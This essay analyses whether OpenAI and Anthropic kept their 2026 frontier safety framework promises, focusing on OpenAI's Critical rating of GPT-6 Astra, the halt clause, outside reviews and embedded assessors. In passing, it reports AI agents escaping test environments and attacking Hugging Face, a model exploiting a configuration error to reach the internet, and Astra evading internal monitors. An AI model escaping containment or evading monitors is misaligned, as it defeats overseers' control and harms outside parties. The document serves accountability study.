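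### Astra and the order to halt

OpenAI faced a stricter placeholder rule, which requires it to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level. In cybersecurity, the halt lasts until the company has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

OpenAI was also dealing with a separate security incident in summer 2026. In July, agents running on its experimental models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved.

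| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July attack | Paused research work that could run code or use tools to reach the internet, and paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| August 7 | Announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Reported that its largest planned training run was on hold while smaller runs continued |
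| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI later described the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face attack, made to secure its training systems, so it may not have been the halt that the framework required. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, which went beyond Astra but was less than a full halt.

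OpenAI responded more selectively to the possible Critical rating. On August 7 it paused only the internal activities with Astra that fell short of its new security rules. It said it was taking these steps so that "further development of this model happens safely and securely". The framework also uses the phrase "further development" to describe what must stop.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. "Slow" fairly describes what happened, but the framework uses the word "halt".

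By August 18, some Astra training and testing met the new rules and was going ahead. OpenAI said a significant number of other workloads remained paused, and that it was moving safety and alignment work to the secure systems first. It held back the large training run for future versions of Astra while it set higher security standards for the run, then restarted it four days before announcing that Astra had reached the Critical level. On September 1, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

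### Whether OpenAI kept the clause

OpenAI could argue that the clause requiring a halt didn't apply in August. The clause covers models that reach the Critical level, and the company had said only that it couldn't rule this out. For models that OpenAI forecasts will reach that level, a separate passage requires extra safeguards during development, but not a halt. OpenAI had no equivalent of Anthropic's rule that a model counts as having crossed a threshold unless the company can show otherwise.

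This argument has some merit, but it gives the company a reason to delay its determination. Development can continue while the answer remains "cannot rule out", and the large run restarted during that period.

Some development of Astra continued throughout August, and the large run was under way by September. If the clause did apply, either from August 7 or from September 1, OpenAI complied only if it had already specified the safeguards. Whether it had depends on what "specified" means.

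| What OpenAI must have done to "specify" the safeguards | If the clause applied from August 7 | If it applied from September 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen them internally | Arguably kept | Kept |
| Published a Critical standard | Broken | Doubtful |
| Added that standard to the framework | Broken | Broken |

The most lenient interpretation makes the clause very easy to satisfy. In its August 7 announcement, OpenAI listed several stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and better protection for the weights. OpenAI could say that it specified the safeguards the day it first needed them, so the required halt lasted no time. But it isn't clear that the list was complete. OpenAI wrote on August 18 that it had defined stronger security requirements in the weeks since the July attack and had only started to implement them.

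Publication is a harder test, and the September 1 announcement meets it only on a generous reading. Its section on safeguards for Critical capabilities requires models to robustly refuse to help attackers, and requires OpenAI to be able to quickly detect and contain harmful actions that a model takes by itself. The section describes these aims without saying how well the safeguards must work, so another company couldn't use it to check whether its own protections were good enough.

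The framework gives some support to the strictest interpretation. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. Although OpenAI didn't promise this, the statement suggests it meant to put the missing safeguards in that update. A reader of both passages in 2025 would probably have expected development to stop until the new version appeared, and by that standard OpenAI didn't keep the clause.

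OpenAI may still have achieved much of what the clause was for. Read literally, the clause would let OpenAI resume development after listing safeguards but before building any, though another part of the framework requires sufficient protection during development. OpenAI never published a full standard, but it made individual projects wait until they had stronger protection. If the aim was to avoid developing a dangerous model without safeguards, making projects wait was probably better than publishing a good list.

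OpenAI could have resolved most of this with one sentence saying either that the clause didn't yet apply or that it regarded the controls on its list as the Critical standard. It didn't mention the clause in any of its three announcements between August 7 and September 1. Honest uncertainty about Astra doesn't explain the omission, because the company knew what it had specified and how it interpreted its own rule.

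The company may not have said publicly whether it had kept to its framework because a statement could help someone suing it. It may also have been rushed, since the staff who could have written the statement were busy securing the company's systems and preparing a launch.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the company's promise in looser terms than the written clause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety. The written clause is triggered by a model's level of capability and names the action to take, while Altman's version leaves both the trigger and the action open. If the vagueness is strategic, we would expect this kind of restatement when the time comes to keep a promise, though a short social media post isn't a careful account of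 company policy.

### The decision to release Astra

On September 1 OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and, in the same post, that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. When given very hard tasks in another test, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

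These are large improvements, but the announcement didn't give the levels of effectiveness that the framework requires OpenAI to set for its safeguards. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI set a required level, or whether the rise from 59% to 91.5% met it. About one attempt in 12 still got past the model's own refusals, so the decision also depended on other layers of protection.

OpenAI was fairly open about the weaknesses. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its tests didn't establish that the model was reliable in other settings. A company interested only in appearances would have had little reason to publish either statement, although the warning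 would have been more useful before the release.

OpenAI also limited what it released. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features at first, and that OpenAI accepted this would block some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards might slow or stop ordinary tasks by mistake.

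### What the Astra episode says about motive

The best evidence for OpenAI's honesty is that it rated Astra Critical. A company that wanted to avoid its own rule could have found that the model fell slightly short, because the definition is loose. For instance, the definition refers to "many" hardened systems without saying how many. OpenAI announced that the model might be Critical within about a day of first suspecting it, and confirmed the rating before the launch.

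Two things weaken this evidence. OpenAI had just disclosed that other models it had built had attacked a real company, so people might not have believed a reassuring verdict. And when a company tells the public that a model is too good at hacking, it also tells customers that the model is very capable. Neither explanation shows that OpenAI was insincere, but both mean it had somewhat less to lose from the rating than it seems.

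The rating also bears on Karnofsky's argument that a drastic consequence puts pressure on staff to deny that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI had promised to halt, which is about as drastic as a consequence can be, yet it declared a crossing. Perhaps the pressure is weaker than Karnofsky thinks, or perhaps OpenAI's staff felt little of it because they expected to satisfy the clause by writing their own specification. In that case, the loose word "specified" made it easier to be honest about Astra's abilities but weakened the promise to halt.

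OpenAI said that meeting its new standards had brought great cost and delays to its research. It released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical, but nobody outside the company knows when it had planned to release Astra, so the length of the delay is unclear. OpenAI also had commercial and legal reasons to secure its systems after the July attack, whatever its framework required. According to Axios, the company told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack, but the timing makes it hard to separate the attack's influence from the framework's.

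Anthropic reached a different conclusion that August, saying it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios called this a bit of a reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two companies in public. The companies had different models and recent incidents, so one decision doesn't show that the other was wrong.

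OpenAI stopped work again in the autumn. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported in September that the company was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

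These decisions are evidence that vague standards can restrain companies. OpenAI held back a model, but outsiders couldn't see the standard it used, so they couldn't have predicted the decision or objected if OpenAI had released the model. The episode is evidence about the people applying the standard in September 2026, but much weaker evidence of what their successors will do.

### What the critics have focused on

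The most prominent complaints against OpenAI have been about other promises. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accuses it of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times in 2026. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the accusation rests on OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework. There OpenAI says it will place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

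OpenAI published no tiers for GPT-6 Astra or for two GPT-5.6 releases earlier in the summer. Instead, it assessed them under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company told Forlini it was confident it had complied with the law.

This complaint is easier to judge than the one about the halt clause, because a reader can check whether the tiers are there. Uncertainty about risk is a poor excuse for leaving them out. If OpenAI didn't know which tier Astra belonged in, it could have published a range or used the highest one. The case shows that precise promises make it easier for outsiders to tell whether a company kept them, which is also why its lawyers might want fewer of them.

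In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what EconoTimes reported were at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming strict control over its experiments while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company deliberately left out protections during testing that it used in its public products. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

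If they are true, they raise the question of whether OpenAI met its requirements for High, the level below Critical. OpenAI had treated models as High in cybersecurity since February, and the framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before "large-scale internal deployment" of such models. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitoring before the attack didn't cover every training run or other use of models with tools. Whether that broke the framework depends partly on whether experiments and tests count as deployment, another term the company could have defined.

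*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* identified this weak point when the 2025 framework came out, more than a year before the July attack. It praised OpenAI for including risks from misaligned models inside the company, but called the planned safeguards against them inadequate. Its author was also moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity.

Who now does this work is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains. If the company did reorganise the team just before its hardest determination, that might help explain why nobody publicly explained the halt clause. Any reorganisation apparently didn't stop OpenAI from reaching an unwelcome conclusion about Astra.

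### The framework that OpenAI promised

OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. On September 28 it wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. That rule would be much more demanding than the old one, which applied only to models at the Critical level. But OpenAI offered its list of practices only as initial guidelines.

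OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18 and describes the company's practices in research, internal use and public release. EconoTimes reported that models and their safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. The document is useful, but it doesn't replace the framework. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new framework by early December, more than three months after it announced the rewrite.

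OpenAI has given two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a Critical rating in cybersecurity. At least three of its models have now reached a level for which the 2025 framework lists no safeguards.

The delay is understandable because staff are still discovering what works and have good reason not to settle every detail yet. OpenAI found another security gap in September that a standard written in August might have missed. But OpenAI already tells its own teams which controls a project needs before it can go ahead. It could publish those rules as a provisional Critical standard, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

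## Tests and disclosures that could still separate the two readings

Outsiders can learn more about motives before OpenAI publishes its new framework. OpenAI and Anthropic keep separate documents for regulators, so each has covered many subjects twice. If a company knew the same things when it wrote both documents but was exact in one and vague in the other, ignorance can't explain the difference.

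### Voluntary and legal documents side by side

Anthropic announced its legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). OpenAI's equivalent is the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. On some subjects, each company's voluntary document covers less than its legal one, even though OpenAI says that its voluntary Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

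| Subject | Voluntary framework | Legal document |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation (OpenAI) | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 | Three risk tiers |
| Loss of control (OpenAI) | No category | Three risk tiers |
| Cyberattacks (Anthropic) | No capability threshold | Tiered system of evaluation |
| "Catastrophic risk" (Anthropic) | "Plain meaning", with no figures | Deals with the definitions in the law |

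OpenAI has written risk tiers for losing control of a model, so immature science can't be the whole reason that its Preparedness Framework has none. An innocent explanation is that the European Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to cover these dangers, whereas a company writing a voluntary framework can concentrate on whatever it considers worst. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyber risks out of its core threats, but understands the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough on their own. That is a disagreement about priorities, which does little to explain why wording is vague.

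Comparing the legal and voluntary versions passage by passage would be more informative. If only the legal version is exact, the company evidently knew enough to be exact but was so only when a regulator asked. If only the voluntary version is exact, the most likely explanation is legal caution. We would expect both to be equally vague if the company didn't know enough to be exact, though self-interest could also produce this result.

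The comparison works best for documents written close together. Anthropic published its compliance framework about two months before the 2026 rewrite of its policy. OpenAI's two documents are 13 months apart, so the company may have learned how to write the tiers during that time. OpenAI's rewritten Preparedness Framework will allow a fairer test.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" affects how much the voluntary promises cover. The definition in California's law includes certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic uses the term for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". An AI-assisted chemical attack that killed 500 people could meet the legal definition without clearly meeting Anthropic's.

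The innocent explanation is a good one. Different laws can define the term differently, and a policy tied to one law's definition would have to change whenever legislators changed a number in it. Anthropic also says it wants the policy to stay focused on the risks it prioritises most. But it could keep that focus and still give its own figure, as it did in 2023.

### One estimate in two versions

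Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is a closer match, because the company wrote public and private versions of it at the same time. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't yet doubled the pace. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

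METR, which read the private version, calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that the factor was 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference matters because a doubled pace of AI progress is part of one route to Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The public sentence fairly summarises the central estimate but leaves out the possibility that the true figure might be closer to the threshold. Anthropic may have had good commercial reasons to hide the underlying figures, but it could have said that a factor above 2 was plausible without revealing how it did its research.

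This is modest evidence that self-interest affected the wording. It isn't good evidence of a plan to mislead, since Anthropic gave the private version to an outside reviewer who could describe the difference. The example also shows that convenient wording isn't always vague, because the more definite sentence was the more reassuring one.

### What the law can enforce

California mainly holds AI developers to their own written commitments. According to Anthropic's summary of the law, developers must publish a risk summary before deploying a powerful new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and give the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also protect whistleblowers, and they face monetary penalties if they break the commitments in their frameworks.

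This makes exact promises riskier than vague ones. A company that takes 40 minutes to answer an alert has broken a promise to answer within 30 minutes, but probably not a promise to answer "promptly". The law also lets companies revise their frameworks, and they have 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and a justification.

New York's similar RAISE Act will require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers.

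The European Union has stronger powers. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the Commission can examine a model itself, it depends less on how the company worded its promises.

Regulators also ask about some subjects that voluntary frameworks treat loosely. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the European Code, has headings for the allocation of resources and for independent external assessors. Passages on these two subjects would be good to compare, because a company needs little science to put a number on either.

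OpenAI has made further commitments to state attorneys general. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that these cover the decisions behind the Hugging Face attack, such as how to supervise an unreleased model and how quickly to resume training. If the group is right, OpenAI can't escape those commitments just by revising its Preparedness Framework.

Companies' lobbying is also informative. Anthropic opposes overriding state AI laws with a federal law unless the federal law is at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic proposes. A company trying to keep its options open would probably prefer a weak federal law that replaced the state ones. Anthropic also endorsed California's law, but that limited its options less, since the company noted at the time that the law would formalise practices it already followed.

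### Disclosures that would be costly to fake

The best disclosures are those that an honest company could make fairly easily and a strategically vague one would want to avoid, because evidence that either could easily provide does less to tell them apart.

| Disclosure | Cost to an honest company | Extra cost to a strategic company | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts for placeholders | Some forecasts will be wrong | Everyone can see it stalling | OpenAI has given no date for its Critical standard |
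| Revision rules fixed in advance | It corrects mistakes more slowly | It can't loosen a rule just before the rule applies | Anthropic publishes changes by the day they take effect |
| An outside body to interpret wording | It loses some arguments | Loose wording stops being useful | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets its policy |
| Publicly graded goals | It has to admit failures | It has to do work it would rather avoid | Anthropic's Roadmap |
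| Drafting records | Some comments will be embarrassing | The records may reveal its motive | No company has published them |

A dated forecast is useful because it can include uncertainty. OpenAI could announce, for example, a 70% chance of publishing its Critical standard by a certain date. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if OpenAI publishes the standard by that date and 0.49 if it doesn't.

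This method penalises exaggeration. If the true chance is 70%, saying so gives an expected score of

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

If a company believes it has a 70% chance of meeting a commitment, announcing 95% to sound more committed would give it an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025, or about 0.27. That is worse than the 0.21 it would expect from announcing 70%, since lower scores are better. Outsiders could learn a good deal from ten or twenty such forecasts, although a single one proves little.

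A simple revision rule would delay any change that loosens a commitment while letting stricter ones take effect immediately. Under a 60-day delay, Anthropic's amendment of May 14, 2025, which narrowed its security standard, would have taken effect on July 13, which was 52 days after the company released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, postpone the release or admit that it fell short. An honest company would sometimes have to follow a mistaken rule for two months, so it might want an emergency exception that somebody outside management has to approve.

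Anthropic already commissions an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year, but the review covers procedure, not substantive outcomes. A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic wrote a risk report without deciding whether its argument was "strong". Other outside organisations may be willing to do more. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Miles Brundage had founded a non-profit called AVERI to press for independent safety audits.

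Interpreting a disputed clause requires much less access than a full audit. To decide whether OpenAI had "specified" safeguards for Astra, a panel would mainly have needed the framework, OpenAI's list of controls and the date of the list, and it wouldn't have needed to test Astra.

Drafting records offer the best chance of distinguishing deliberate vagueness from motivated judgement. If an early draft contained an exact figure, a comment might show whether somebody removed it because the evidence was weak or because the figure could delay a launch. An outside reader could inspect the drafts of a few disputed clauses and publish a summary.

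Lawyers would probably object, since an embarrassing comment could end up in court. Staff might also write less candidly if they knew outsiders would read their comments, so existing drafts are more valuable than a promise to release future ones. California's lawsuit against OpenAI might make some internal documents public anyway, although it concerns the company's experiments and its public claims about them more than the drafting of its framework.

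### Anthropic's public goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap comes closest to a set of publicly graded goals. Anthropic promises to report whether it achieves each goal and to keep old versions of the Roadmap online. It must also discuss changes to the goals and any failures to meet them in its Risk Reports. Outsiders can therefore check whether Anthropic made a goal easier before declaring it complete.

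The rule against lowering goals that prove too hard is weaker than it may sound. Anthropic promises only to "strive" to follow it, and allows changes that reflect a better understanding of the risks. A team about to miss a target can usually justify lowering it by citing something learned since the target was set.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched its ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both goals were largely under its control, and launching a research project is much easier than getting results from it. The goal of outperforming its bug bounty programme, which it reported completing in October, was harder and came with a standard for success.

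Those three successes don't show that the goals were too easy. If each goal had a 70% chance of success and the results were independent, all three would succeed about 34% of the time. Ten successes in a row would happen less than 3% of the time, so a run that long would suggest that Anthropic was setting easy goals or grading itself generously. The first missed goal will be more informative, especially if Anthropic reports it plainly and leaves the original target in place.

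### Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, publicly criticised part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR concluded that the evidence in the report didn't adequately support that claim.

Much of that evidence came from a survey of 16 staff. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, partly because it was so small. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

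METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what the company planned to change after the criticism. A company that cared only about its reputation would have had good reason to avoid this disclosure.

Anthropic has kept considerable control over what reviewers publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. But they describe the review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

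METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Brinsa, between August and October it saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and it interviewed researchers. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

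This reason is plausible, and Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But readers can't check the evidence, and Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. The arrangement is good evidence that Anthropic will let outsiders reach unwelcome conclusions, but weaker evidence that the public can rely on Anthropic's disclosures.

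Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when two conditions hold. First, the Risk Report covers a model that the company considers "highly capable", meaning it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Second, the public version leaves out so much that readers can't meaningfully assess the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can decide that the second condition is met.

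In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold, so the requirement should now apply to the next heavily redacted report. The trust can also request a review at any time, but Mowshowitz noted in August that it hadn't requested one for that month's report. Its next decision will show whether it wants to use this power.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. In November the company announced a pilot with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but the pilot's terms are much narrower than what Altman promised.

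| Organisation | Assignment | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second assessment of its monitors planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
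| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without payment from OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and can ask it to redact non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it can report which requests OpenAI declined, and it will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

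Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the limits on its work, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. Under other terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

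Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in motive, because staff are more likely to discuss on Slack why they chose a loose word than in a formal report.

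OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before outsiders publish them. Constantin (2026) reported this in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* as one of the company's seven principles for outside assessments. Such a delay protects the public when the problem is a security flaw, but it mostly protects the company if the problem is a broken promise.

OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That explanation is reasonable for a pilot. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI hasn't met Altman's promise. He notes that the company presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

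Altman's promise sounded firmer than the contracts, and he made it when OpenAI was under public pressure after the Hugging Face attack, which fits the strategic reading. But OpenAI agreed that assessors could describe their restrictions, which makes the gap easy to see. The pilot's bigger limitation for separating the two readings is that assessors will study models, tests and monitoring, and none of the announced assignments includes deciding whether OpenAI kept to its own framework.

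### Five dated predictions

These predictions can help to separate honest uncertainty from self-interest, but not deliberate strategy from motivated judgement.

1. By April 30, 2027, an outside reviewer will have published a full review of Anthropic's next Risk Report. The report is due by the end of February, and Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days. A full review would slightly favour honesty. If Anthropic withholds important evidence but decides that the redactions aren't significant, or changes the rule that requires a review, this would favour the strategic reading.
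2. By June 30, 2027, OpenAI will have published safeguards for models with Critical cyber capabilities, including a required level of effectiveness for at least one safeguard. Publication would favour honesty. If the gap remains ten months after OpenAI rated Astra Critical, this would favour the strategic reading, and haste would no longer be a convincing excuse.
3. By June 30, 2027, Transluce will have begun its planned follow-up at OpenAI with broader access, including the right to publish findings about internal-only models. This would favour OpenAI's explanation that it started small because standards didn't exist. If the follow-up doesn't happen or has the same restrictions, this would favour the strategic reading.
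4. By September 30, 2027, Anthropic will not have raised its threshold for automated AI research so that its models fall short of it again. Keeping the threshold, or adding a higher one above it, would favour honesty. Raising it would favour the strategic reading, unless AI progress had clearly slowed.
5. By December 31, 2027, Anthropic will have reported missing at least one Roadmap goal without lowering it. This would favour honesty. A perfect record on ten or more goals, or a goal that becomes easier just before its deadline, would favour the strategic reading.

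The table gives rough guesses at the probability of each prediction under each reading. The last two columns show how far each result would move the odds, and readers who disagree with these guesses can substitute their own.

| Prediction | Chance if honest | Chance if strategic | If it comes true | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of Anthropic's report | 85% | 60% | 1.4 to 1 for honesty | 2.7 to 1 for strategy |
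| OpenAI's Critical safeguards | 70% | 35% | 2 to 1 for honesty | 2.2 to 1 for strategy |
| Broader access for Transluce | 60% | 35% | 1.7 to 1 for honesty | 1.6 to 1 for strategy |
| Anthropic's research threshold not raised | 85% | 55% | 1.5 to 1 for honesty | 3 to 1 for strategy |
| A missed Roadmap goal, reported and not lowered | 60% | 25% | 2.4 to 1 for honesty | 1.9 to 1 for strategy |
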